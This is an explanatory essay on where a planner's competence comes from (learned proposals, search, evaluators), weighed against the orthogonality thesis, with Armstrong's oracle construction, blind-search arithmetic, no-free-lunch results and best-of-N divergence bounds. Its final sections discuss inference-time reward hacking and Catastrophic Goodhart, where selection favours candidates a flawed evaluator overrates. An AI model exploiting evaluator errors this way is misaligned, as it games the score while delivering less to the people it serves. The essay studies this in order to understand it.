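# Learned Proposal Distributions and the Source of Planning Competence

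## How is a predictor supposed to become an agent with any goal?

In artificial intelligence, a planner chooses what to do by considering some possible actions, predicting the result of each, and carrying out the one whose result scores best. Most nontrivial problems offer far too many actions to consider, so the planner needs a way to choose which ones to examine. In many modern systems, a network trained on data gives each action a probability, and the planner examines the likely ones. These probabilities make up a proposal distribution.

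How much of a planner's skill lies in its proposals is an engineering question that also bears on the orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of AI. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) formulates the thesis as the claim that, in principle, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final, or terminal, goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his basic reason for the thesis is that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". One way to illustrate this is to start with a machine that only predicts and has no goals, and then connect a goal to it.

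### The oracle and the paperclips

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong builds an agent by combining an oracle with an AI of only human ability that has some goal G. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong supposes that the oracle is superintelligent and that its answers are accurate, including those about the likely consequences of a decision. The other AI asks the oracle what would follow from each action it considers, then takes the action that best accomplishes G. This procedure is the same for any G. Armstrong concludes that the two together would be a superintelligent AI with goal G.

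Armstrong mainly uses the construction to argue that if the orthogonality thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle, because anyone who had one could attach it to a goal of their choice. He finds that hard to believe, since any superintelligence must be able to look ahead, design actions, predict their consequences and pick the best. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that only machines with certain goals can have this general skill, and that a machine would lose it if its goals changed.

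Earlier in the same paper, Armstrong imagines something similar to the oracle but more extreme. A supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent grasp of physics, calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. He calls the two together an "ultimate agent".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar line between advising and acting in a discussion that the gwern.net essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates to July 2011. *Tools versus agents* quotes his description of a "tool", which calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data, and then reports the answer to a user in a readable form. An "agent" makes the same calculation and executes the action. On this account, an adviser and an agent differ only in what they do after all the hard work, including finding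 the action, is done.

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument differently in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines aliens who credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would need to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips would result from following a given policy π0 (a whole way of behaving), and how can one search out a policy π for which that number is high? Neither question requires anyone to believe that paperclips matter. Yudkowsky argues that there could therefore be an agent that works out the answers and acts on them without being paid, because it wants paperclips.

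### The parts of a planner

Suppose that someone has to cook dinner for six by eight o'clock with whatever is in the house. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the contents of the fridge, the time, and the guest who eats no meat. An *action* is anything the cook can do next, such as lighting the oven, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The cook knows roughly what would happen if the rice stayed on the heat for another ten minutes. That knowledge is the *outcome predictor*, which machine-learning researchers call a world model or a dynamics model. The *objective* is the rule for how good an outcome is, here something like six people fed on time and nobody ill. The *evaluator* is whatever applies that rule to a dinner that does not exist yet, and it has a separate name because its judgement can be wrong. *Search* is the procedure of taking a candidate plan, predicting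 its outcome, scoring it, keeping or dropping it, and then trying another.

Planning also requires candidate plans. In front of the open fridge, the cook thinks of an omelette, a risotto, perhaps a soup, but not of freezing the eggs or the countless other things a person could do in a kitchen. The *proposal distribution* is how likely each possible plan is to be considered, and nearly all of an experienced cook's proposals are edible. A novice with the same fridge, the same tastes and a book that gives correct predictions for any action could still take a very long time to make dinner if few of the plans they thought to check were any good.

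Suppose a planner in state *s* draws a set *C* of candidate actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ from a proposal distribution *q*(*a* | *s*). It predicts the outcome *f*(*s*, *a*) of each candidate and takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest under the objective *U*. A better *f* makes the predictions more accurate, and a different *U* changes the ranking, but neither adds anything to *C*. If *C* contains only bad actions, the planner will choose a bad action even if its predictions and evaluations are perfect.

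The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. A *reward* is a number that the system receives as it goes along, and the objective is in effect the total of these rewards. A *policy* is a rule π(*a* | *s*) that gives a probability to each action in each state. A cook who has made risotto a hundred times acts directly from a policy, putting the onion in the pan without comparing plans. If the cook instead checks the first few ideas that come to mind before starting on one, the same habits serve as a proposal distribution. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. The cook uses one when a glance at the stove at half past seven brings a sinking feeling that dinner will be late. Each value function is specific to one objective, so an estimate of whether dinner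 will be on time can't be used to judge whether it will be cheap.

The construction with the oracle assumes that these parts can be separated. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on the blog beren.io, describes a system in which a world model predicts consequences, a reward function ranks them, a planner finds the highest-ranked plan, and an engineer can swap any of the three without disturbing the others. Many trained systems are not built this way. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy or a value function directly instead of planning with a predictor. The reward shapes the learned weights, so a policy learned for one reward may be very bad under another. Engineers build such systems anyway because running a trained policy takes far less computation than full planning at every step. The essay does not list proposals as a separate part. They fall within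 the planner, and the dispute is over whether the planner is as free of goals as the list implies.

### Where the candidates come from

Yudkowsky asks how many paperclips a policy π0 would yield, which an outcome predictor could answer if it also counted paperclips. He also asks how to find a policy with a high yield, which is a search problem. Neither question covers how π0 was picked for consideration or which policy the search should try next.

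Yudkowsky's thesis allows for the difficulty of search, since it holds that agents are only as tractable as their goals. If nobody could work out how to achieve something even for an enormous payment, he does not claim that an agent with that goal would do any better. One of his examples of a hopeless goal is to make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. He treats making paperclips as tractable because humans could do it. But humans already know about wire and factories, and Yudkowsky remarks that they would not forget to harvest and eat food in the meantime. The example therefore shows that the search for ways to make paperclips is easy for something with a human stock of ideas. In his favour, nobody acquired those ideas for the sake of paperclips, so at least some proposals must be useful for goals other than the ones that produced them.

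In Armstrong's construction, the candidates come from the human-level AI. By his definition, this AI can do any task at least as well as an average human could, and it has goal G before anyone connects it to the oracle. The construction therefore starts with a competent agent and improves its foresight, rather than turning a predictor into an agent. The improvement could be very large, since most people would do better if they could check their plans with an infallible adviser. It is less clear that the result should be called a superintelligence. Someone with average knowledge of chemistry could ask the oracle whether a certain molecule would cure a certain disease, but would first have to come up with the molecule.

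Armstrong could reply that the human-level AI can ask the oracle which action would serve G best. That too is a question about the world, and a superintelligent oracle might well answer it. But I think an oracle that can answer such a question does more than predict, so this reply keeps the conclusion only by giving up the premise that the oracle is just a predictor.

A planner that accepts any goal is a much stronger assumption than a machine that predicts consequences. The planner has to pick one action out of all the possible ones, so it must contain a search and its own source of candidates. Armstrong's closing summary mentions oracles and "general purpose planners" together, which suggests that he would accept the stronger assumption.

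The gap between a predictor and an agent closes if asking questions takes no time or compute. An agent advised by the supercomputer outside the universe could ask about every action open to it and would need no proposals. If the number of questions is limited, something has to choose which ones to ask. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) argues that the main purpose of a world model is to simulate all actionable possibilities of the real world for purposeful reasoning and acting, but no finite machine will run all those simulations.

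*Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer draft of Yudkowsky's article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia that first carried the text, comes close to addressing this problem. It concedes that an efficient agent must choose which questions to spend computing power on, and that this choice "seems to invoke some ordering". Deciding what to think about therefore already looks like a matter of preference. The draft suggests an answer based on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, but does not develop it. If that idea is right, a paperclip maker and a philanthropist would find many of the same questions worth asking.

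### Three claims to test

The objection to the oracle construction bundles together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Blind search draws candidates without any information about which are likely to be good. The claim is that in large action spaces, no feasible number of draws gives a reasonable chance of finding a good one. This rests partly on arithmetic, and a planner that did well on a large problem with uninformed candidates would be evidence against it.

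Researchers can test whether proposals supply most of a planner's competence by removing or replacing parts of working planners. They can run the policy without search, run the search with uninformative proposals, or replace the predictor with a worse one, and compare the results. But if a planner needs both proposals and search to work, removing either will make it fail, so those failures don't show how much each contributes.

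*Proposals contain goals.* One could test this by giving a planner a new objective, keeping its old proposal distribution, and checking whether it still produces candidates that are good by the new standard. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar possibility in a comment preserved on Arbital. He suggested that there may be no way to direct "generic" medium-level behaviour towards an arbitrary goal unless that behaviour already reflects the goal. He offered this as one plausible way for orthogonality to fail, not as something he had shown.

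A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Blind search might be hopeless, yet learned proposals might contribute little if a good value function steers the search towards promising plans. Proposals might also supply nearly all of a planner's competence without containing a final goal, if they capture only a general sense of what works, such as how to open doors, borrow money or write a program that runs. In that case, a planner given a new objective could reuse the old proposals and lose very little. The objection is most serious when the proposals are both indispensable and tied to the goal for which the system learned them.

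### Three strengths of the orthogonality thesis

How these claims would affect the orthogonality thesis depends on how strong a version of the thesis is meant. In its weakest form, the thesis is only that, for more or less any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist. Armstrong excludes goals too complex for the agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis does not require every design to accept every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of the idealised agent AIXI, whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. A single architecture that resists a new goal is therefore not a counterexample to this form of the thesis.

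In Yudkowsky's stronger version of the thesis, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake need not be twisted, complicated or less efficient than other agents, and it faces no difficulty beyond finding policies that produce paperclips. Christiano (2015) asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a very dumb search with a vast amount of computing power, or whether it must also use that power well. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in its technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though he would then call it "very likely". The only robust argument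 he saw was that agents with unbounded computing power are probably orthogonal, which he noted "doesn't speak to efficiency".

Small losses of efficiency might not matter much. In a toy model by Christiano, two projects race, and the productivity of each varies randomly by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He worried more about misjudging the size of the loss, since someone arguing sloppily can easily conclude that one approach is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. A planner that had to give up its learned proposals whenever its goal changed could suffer a very large loss that is easy to underestimate in this way.

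The most demanding version of the thesis is that *we could build* such agents from parts we have or can get. Bostrom does not claim this. He says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be practically easy, even for someone who knew how to construct the intelligence. Armstrong does argue about agents that people could build, in the part of his paper that includes the oracle, but he allows that his results do not "prove" the thesis for them. Arbital calls a claim of this kind "value loadability", meaning that at least one humanly feasible way of developing advanced agents lets the developers choose the goal.

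The claim that an agent can be built with any goal has an easier and a harder reading. A forum repost of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while running. Training a new set of proposals for each goal would satisfy the design version. The oracle construction is meant to provide something closer to the runtime version, since the same oracle is supposed to work with any goal attached to it.

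In a comment on Arbital, the mathematician Anton Geraschenko (2016) complained that people switch between readings like these without noticing. He wrote that the thesis can be "true-but-useless" when its supporters defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. Unlimited computing power supports only the modest version, because an agent that can examine every action doesn't need proposals. The other two versions depend heavily on what an agent can find with the computing power it actually has.

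## Why does trying actions blindly fail?

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the planner has ten options at each step, and exactly one sequence of choices succeeds. There are then 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible plans. Identifying the one that succeeds takes log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. The planner can use a perfect outcome predictor as often as it likes, limited only by time. For each plan, the predictor outputs only success or failure.

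Blind search draws plans at random and checks each one. Let *p* be the probability that a single draw succeeds, and *E* the average number of draws needed. The planner makes one draw and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start over, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. In the example, that is ten billion draws. The actual number varies widely. A planner that stops after 1/*p* draws has about a 63% chance of finding the plan, and it needs roughly three times as many draws for a 95% chance. If it never rechecks a plan, the average falls by half, to five billion. A better predictor can't reduce these numbers, because the one in the example already makes no mistakes. The search is slow because the planner has no basis for checking one plan before another.

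Whether five or ten billion queries is too many depends on how long each one takes. At one query a second, ten billion take about 317 years, but at a million a second they take less than three hours. A task with twenty steps instead of ten has 10²⁰ possible plans, and even the fast predictor would need about three million years to check them all. Making it a thousand times faster would let the planner handle only three more steps in the same time. Blind search therefore works well for short plans with few options. It also works when successes are common. If one plan in a hundred succeeds, finding one takes a hundred draws on average.

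The same thing happens when actions are continuous. If a robot has 21 joints and a movement works only when the command to each joint falls within a particular tenth of its range, a random command works once in 10²¹ tries on average. At a million tries a second, finding one instant of movement would take about 32 million years. Halving the tolerance at every joint multiplies the expected number of tries by 2²¹, or about two million. But if only three of the joints matter for the task, a random command works once in a thousand tries at the original tolerance. The difficulty depends on how many joints have to be right at once, which may be far fewer than the number the robot can move.

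### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, was much more hopeful about random trial. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), wanted to build a machine that could solve problems its designer could not. He argued that getting an answer always means selecting it from a set of possibilities, and that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas". For example, an equation of 13 symbols from an alphabet of 50 takes about 73 bits to write down. He estimated that if the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air were read as a binary code, the equation would turn up more than a hundred thousand times a second. He admired geniuses for their ability to throw out bad ideas.

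Ashby's design couples a device to the part of the world that needs fixing, such as an economy. The device comes to rest only when the economy meets a stated condition, for instance fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Until then it keeps feeding in random changes, perhaps from a noisy vacuum tube. Ashby had a small working example, the Homeostat, made of four connected boxes with needles that had to settle at the centre. When they did not settle, the machine tried new settings from a random collection of about 300,000, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which ones would steady the needles.

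He called this amplification because the designer makes a small selection and the machine makes a large one. For example, someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and a secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection.

The amplifier can use any condition its device can test, so it resembles Armstrong's pairing of an oracle with a goal, except that it experiments on the world instead of relying on predictions. It needs a source varied enough to produce a solution eventually, a test that identifies the solution, and enough time. Ashby knew that the time required was the main problem and devoted the second half of his paper to it.

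One of Ashby's examples has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. That makes 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and a machine testing one a second would need about 10¹⁹⁹³ years to try them all. He then considers running the trials in a fast model instead of in the world, much as the astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune with pencil and paper instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope. An outcome predictor is such a model. If it could test a million combinations every microsecond, the time would fall to about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby describes as "practically no change at all". By his figures, even a superb predictor would barely help blind search on a problem of this size.

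Ashby answered that real problems usually have more structure than this. Four separate objects need 24 numbers to fix their positions and orientations, but the four legs of a chair need only six, because they move together. Where small changes in a design produce small changes in performance, as in much of aircraft design, an engineer can test a sample of designs and move towards the better ones. A searcher can also learn from past experience which regions are unlikely to contain a solution. Best of all, the machine may be able to settle each component separately. The problem with a thousand components then takes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test a second.

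Ashby's chess example shows how much a single constraint can shrink a search. With ten men on each side and about six moves for each man, he estimated that two moves by each player could go in about 6⁴⁰ ways. A machine that checked a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But he counted as if all ten men on a side moved at once, and the rules allow only one man per turn. Each player therefore has about 60 moves, and four turns make 60⁴, or roughly 13 million, sequences. The same machine would check them in 13 seconds. Ashby presented his figure as an upper bound and expected knowledge of the problem to reduce it.

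Ashby also mentions a child who doodles equations, most of them false. Once the child has learned some mathematics, the false ones stop appearing, and the child becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby counts this as selection, but his machine generates candidates at random and then rejects the bad ones, while the child no longer writes down most of the bad ones. In planning terms, experience has improved the child's proposal distribution.

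### Partial credit

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known illustration of how much feedback can shorten a search. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each. The safe then opens after about 500 tries, even though the number of possible combinations is the same.

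The planner with ten steps benefits in the same way if its predictor reports how many steps of a plan are right. It can start with any plan, change one step at a time and see whether the count rises or falls, which takes about fifty queries instead of five billion. The signal doesn't have to show which step is wrong, as long as the planner can change each step separately.

Both cases depend on each part staying right whatever happens to the others. If the correct setting of one dial depended on the other nine, the burglar could not solve them one by one. Simon warned that the safe might overstate the saving in biological evolution, and he offered a more conservative example. Two watchmakers build watches from a thousand parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and then joins them,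 so he loses little work when he is interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Neither man ever picks up the wrong part, so Hora's advantage comes entirely from keeping finished work.

Simon thought that human problem solving, from the most blundering to the most insightful, mixes trial and error with selectivity in varying proportions. He traced the selectivity to two kinds of information: signs of progress during the search and memories of what worked on similar problems. A learned proposal distribution stores the second kind of information.

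A predictor that describes outcomes in detail, instead of reporting only success or failure, will often reveal signs of progress. If the cook asks about a risotto and learns that the rice will burn at twenty to eight, he can rule out that plan and also see what to change. Armstrong's oracle describes consequences, so an agent that understood its answers would not have to search blindly. But the agent would still need the evaluator to judge which failures came close to success. Robot planners make heavy use of such graded scores. The cross-entropy method, for example, repeatedly draws new samples around the best ones so far.

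Graded scores can also mislead. Ashby observed that the value of a chess position can jump sharply as a rook moves up a column square by square, so a good position may be next to bad ones. A planner that always follows the rising score can reach a point where any one change makes things worse.

### Searching without complete plans

A planner does not have to finish a plan before judging it. The algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") finds a cheapest route through a network of states, such as the squares of a maze. It keeps a list of partial routes, and for each one, ending at some state *n*, it calculates

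*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of the route so far and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest *f*, and if two routes lead to the same state, it keeps only the cheaper one. Suppose that *h* never overestimates. When A* picks a route that has reached the goal, no unfinished route can turn out cheaper, because even its optimistic estimate is at least as high. A* has then found a cheapest route while leaving most of the others unexplored.

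A walker on an open square grid can move one square north, south, east or west at a time, and the goal is twenty squares due east. Only one of the 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of twenty moves reaches the goal, so a blind search over complete plans would need about a trillion draws. But huge numbers of these sequences pass through the same squares, so a search that keeps only the best route to each square examines at most the 841 squares within twenty moves of the start, even with no estimate of the remaining distance. With *h* set to the number of moves an unobstructed walker would need, A* examines only the 21 squares on the straight line.

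An estimate like *h* is called a heuristic, and a planner can often derive one without training by problem relaxation. The planner drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the cost of that solution as the estimate. In a maze, it might ignore the walls. Removing walls can shorten the best route but never lengthen it, so the estimate is never too high. This heuristic works for any destination in the maze, though some heuristics are more tied to a particular goal. Relaxation helps less when the dropped constraints strongly affect the solution. For example, if a long dead end leads straight toward the exit, A* will explore much of it before turning back.

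People planning a dinner do something similar. A cook who starts at seven to serve at eight may think only about time at first, which rules out anything that has to braise for three hours without the cook having to picture each dish. The cook then considers the guest who eats no meat, and then what is in the fridge, and each consideration rules out many dinners at once. Such a search works on constraints and smaller problems, and it may compare only a handful of complete plans at the end. A good search procedure can therefore avoid most of the bad plans too, so the failure of blind search does not show that a planner must get its competence from learned suggestions.

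### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People sometimes cite a famous theorem as proof that no search procedure can be good in general. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible costs. A problem is any function *f* that assigns a cost to each candidate. An algorithm tests candidates one after another, never testing the same one twice, and chooses the next from the costs it has seen so far. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of tests *m* and any sequence of observed costs *d*, they prove that

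Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sums run over every possible *f*. Averaged over all problems, then, every algorithm performs equally well. If every function is equally likely, the costs of the candidates tested so far carry no information about the rest. An algorithm that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that descends, and neither beats random guessing.

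The theorem has limits that matter for planning. It counts only tests, not computing time. Wolpert and Macready also exclude branch and bound, which discards whole groups of candidates based on the costs of partial solutions, and A* relies on partial solutions too. Most importantly, the theorem averages over every possible function, and in most of these, similar plans have unrelated results.

As Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The ten-step example qualifies if each of the ten billion plans is equally likely to be the one that works. In that case, no order of testing is better than any other, and their formula gives an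 average of (10¹⁰ + 1)/2 tests, or about five billion. A cleverer search procedure therefore wouldn't help a planner that knows only that one plan works and learns only whether each tested plan succeeds.

Partial credit breaks the condition. If the predictor counts the correct steps, two plans that differ in one step have scores at most one apart, and shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint prove that a set of problems falls outside the theorem if the scores of neighbouring candidates can differ only by some limit, provided that limit is below the largest difference in score that occurs in the set. They also show that closed sets are extremely rare. Of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible sets of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of three bits, only 511 are closed. This rarity doesn't prove that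 practical problems fall outside the closed sets, because practical problems aren't chosen by drawing sets at random. To argue that they do, Igel and Toussaint rely on the more plausible assumption that real search spaces have neighbours and that neighbours tend to have similar scores.

However, escaping the theorem may not bring a large advantage. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) replaces the uniform average with one that gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. Some algorithms then do better than others, but the gain is quite small for large problems, because a problem with one success among many failures is easy to describe and still takes a number of tests proportional to the number of candidates. The ten-step example is one such problem, since 33.2 bits are enough to specify which plan succeeds. The paper cautions against reading this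 result too pessimistically, because the constants in its bounds are likely to be very small in practice.

Wolpert and Macready also point out that a problem's structure helps only if someone knows it and chooses an algorithm that uses it. This applies to every method that improves on blind search. A graded evaluator contains knowledge of what progress towards a particular objective looks like. To divide a problem into parts, the planner has to know which parts it can settle separately, which is a fact about the world. Constraints contain knowledge of which options cannot work. If the planner with ten steps knew a rule that excluded five of the ten options at each step, 5¹⁰ or about 9.8 million plans would remain, so the rule would provide ten bits of information. A rule that excluded eight options at each step would leave only 1,024 plans. A learned proposal distribution can have much the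 same effect without an explicit rule, by making bad options unlikely instead of forbidding them.

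## How much can picking the best of N candidates achieve?

Best-of-N is the simplest way to combine a proposal distribution with an evaluator. The planner draws N candidates, scores them and keeps the best one. Blind search is the special case in which the proposals carry no information. The procedure is the same with learned proposals, so we can work out how much selection adds to what the proposals supply.

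If scores never tie, the best of N candidates falls on average at the 100 × N/(N + 1) percentile of the proposal distribution. The best of nine is at about the 90th percentile and the best of 99 at about the 99th. N/(N + 1) is also the chance that the best candidate would beat one more draw, because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. But a percentile only ranks a candidate against others the planner could propose, which may all be bad.

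### Measuring selection in bits

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose a cook left to habit makes an omelette half the time, a risotto a quarter of the time and soup a quarter of the time. Call these probabilities *Q*, and let *P* be the probabilities after somebody starts choosing among the cook's ideas. The ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is how many times more likely dinner *x* has become. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, with each dinner weighted by its new probability:

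D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

If the cook now always makes soup, soup has become four times as likely, and the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the cook makes soup half the time and each of the other dishes a quarter of the time, the divergence is ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = ¼ of a bit. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is infinite if *P* includes a dinner to which *Q* gives no probability, and best-of-N can never produce that dinner because the cook never thinks of it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

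The 33.2 bits in the ten-step example are also the KL divergence between the blind proposals and a planner that always produces the right plan.

To find the divergence for best-of-N, suppose that no two draws ever have the same score, and describe each candidate by its percentile *u*, a number between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in this range, so its probability density is 1. The best of N lands below *u* only if all N draws do, which happens with probability *u*ᴺ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner, N*u*ᴺ⁻¹. With N = 10, for example, selection makes a candidate at the very top ten times as likely as before and one at the median about fifty times less likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

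D = ∫₀¹ N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ log(N*u*ᴺ⁻¹) d*u* = log N + (N − 1) ∫₀¹ N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ log *u* d*u*.

The last integral equals −1/N, so

D = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For large N this is close to log N − 1. Picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and picking the best of a million gives 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. Once N is large, doubling the number of candidates adds only about one bit.

The formula is exact when scores are continuous and never tie. Many papers had also applied it to language models, whose possible outputs are discrete. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for such models the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Its simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any N, selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a divergence of log 2,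 or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

The formula is accurate when the planner is unlikely to draw the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula's value is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the error is often small. But for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already far off at about twenty samples.

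A million draws therefore can't reliably solve the ten-step problem, because 18.5 bits is well short of 33.2. They find the right plan only once in ten thousand attempts. Nearly all the candidates fail and get the same score, so choosing among them achieves nothing. Better proposals can make up the difference. If a learned distribution gave the right plan a probability of one in a million, it would supply 13.3 of the 33.2 bits, and a million draws would find the plan about 63% of the time.

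### From bits to quality

How much better the chosen candidate is depends on how the scores are distributed. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no selection method, including best-of-N, can raise the average score by more than σ√(2*K*) if the distribution of final choices lies within *K* nats of the proposal distribution. Their proof starts from a general inequality, which implies that the gain is at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive number *t*. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

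The table compares this limit with what best-of-N achieves for normally distributed scores.

| N | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit for that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

No other rule that stayed equally close to the proposal distribution could do much better than best-of-N, but the gains shrink quickly as N grows. Suppose a cook's ideas score 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten will score about 65, the best of a thousand about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Another cook whose ideas average 66 points, with the same spread, would also reach about 99 with only a thousand ideas. Here, generating a thousand times as many candidates helps as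 much as raising the average proposal by 1.6 standard deviations.

In fields such as research or investment, however, a few ideas may be worth more than all the rest together. The scores of such ideas may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proposals' scores are heavy-tailed, an arbitrarily small divergence can raise the average score by any amount. If they are light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average.

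For example, if scores start at 1 and exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*², the average is 2, and one candidate in a million scores above 1,000. If a planner picked such candidates once in a thousand times, the average would double to 4, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could add at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Best-of-N also does much better with heavy tails. The number of bits grows just as slowly with N as before, but each bit can raise the score far more. Under this distribution, the expected best of a thousand is about 56 and the expected best of a million is about 1,770, so a thousandfold increase in N multiplies the result by 32.

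### Choosing at every step

The formula describes a single selection from fixed proposals. A planner can also draw N options at each of *T* steps, keeping the best before moving to the next step. This takes N × *T* evaluations, and the divergence can reach *T* times the value for a single selection, so it grows roughly as *T* log N. Choosing from ten options at each of ten steps takes a hundred evaluations and can yield up to 20 bits of divergence, more than picking the best of a million complete plans.

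Partial credit in the ten-step example brought the same kind of saving. The single-selection formula doesn't cover the cross-entropy method either, because that method changes its proposals after every round.

Beirami and colleagues prove the bound for language models that write several versions of the next block of text, keep the highest-scoring one and continue from there. They report that this method generally achieves the same trade-off as ordinary best-of-N while using an N about ten times smaller. But it requires scores for unfinished text, and they cite an argument that such scores are meaningful only if they amount to a value function.

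An outcome predictor needs a lot of computation to supply these estimates. Suppose the planner with ten steps judged a first step by completing the plan at random and predicting the result. A random completion succeeds once in a billion times after a correct first step and never after a wrong one, so telling the two apart would take about a billion predictions. Stepwise selection takes little computation only if the evaluator can already identify promising beginnings, and then much of the planner's competence is in a value function tied to one objective.

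### Selecting with an imperfect evaluator

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator ranks candidates by their true quality. A formal proof checker can come close to this, but learned evaluators make mistakes, so a candidate can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares the second case to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

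Some scoring errors only make selection less efficient. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The highest-scoring of a thousand candidates scores about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality is only about 2.3 above. A larger N still helps, because the winner's score rises with N and its true quality rises with its score, on average.

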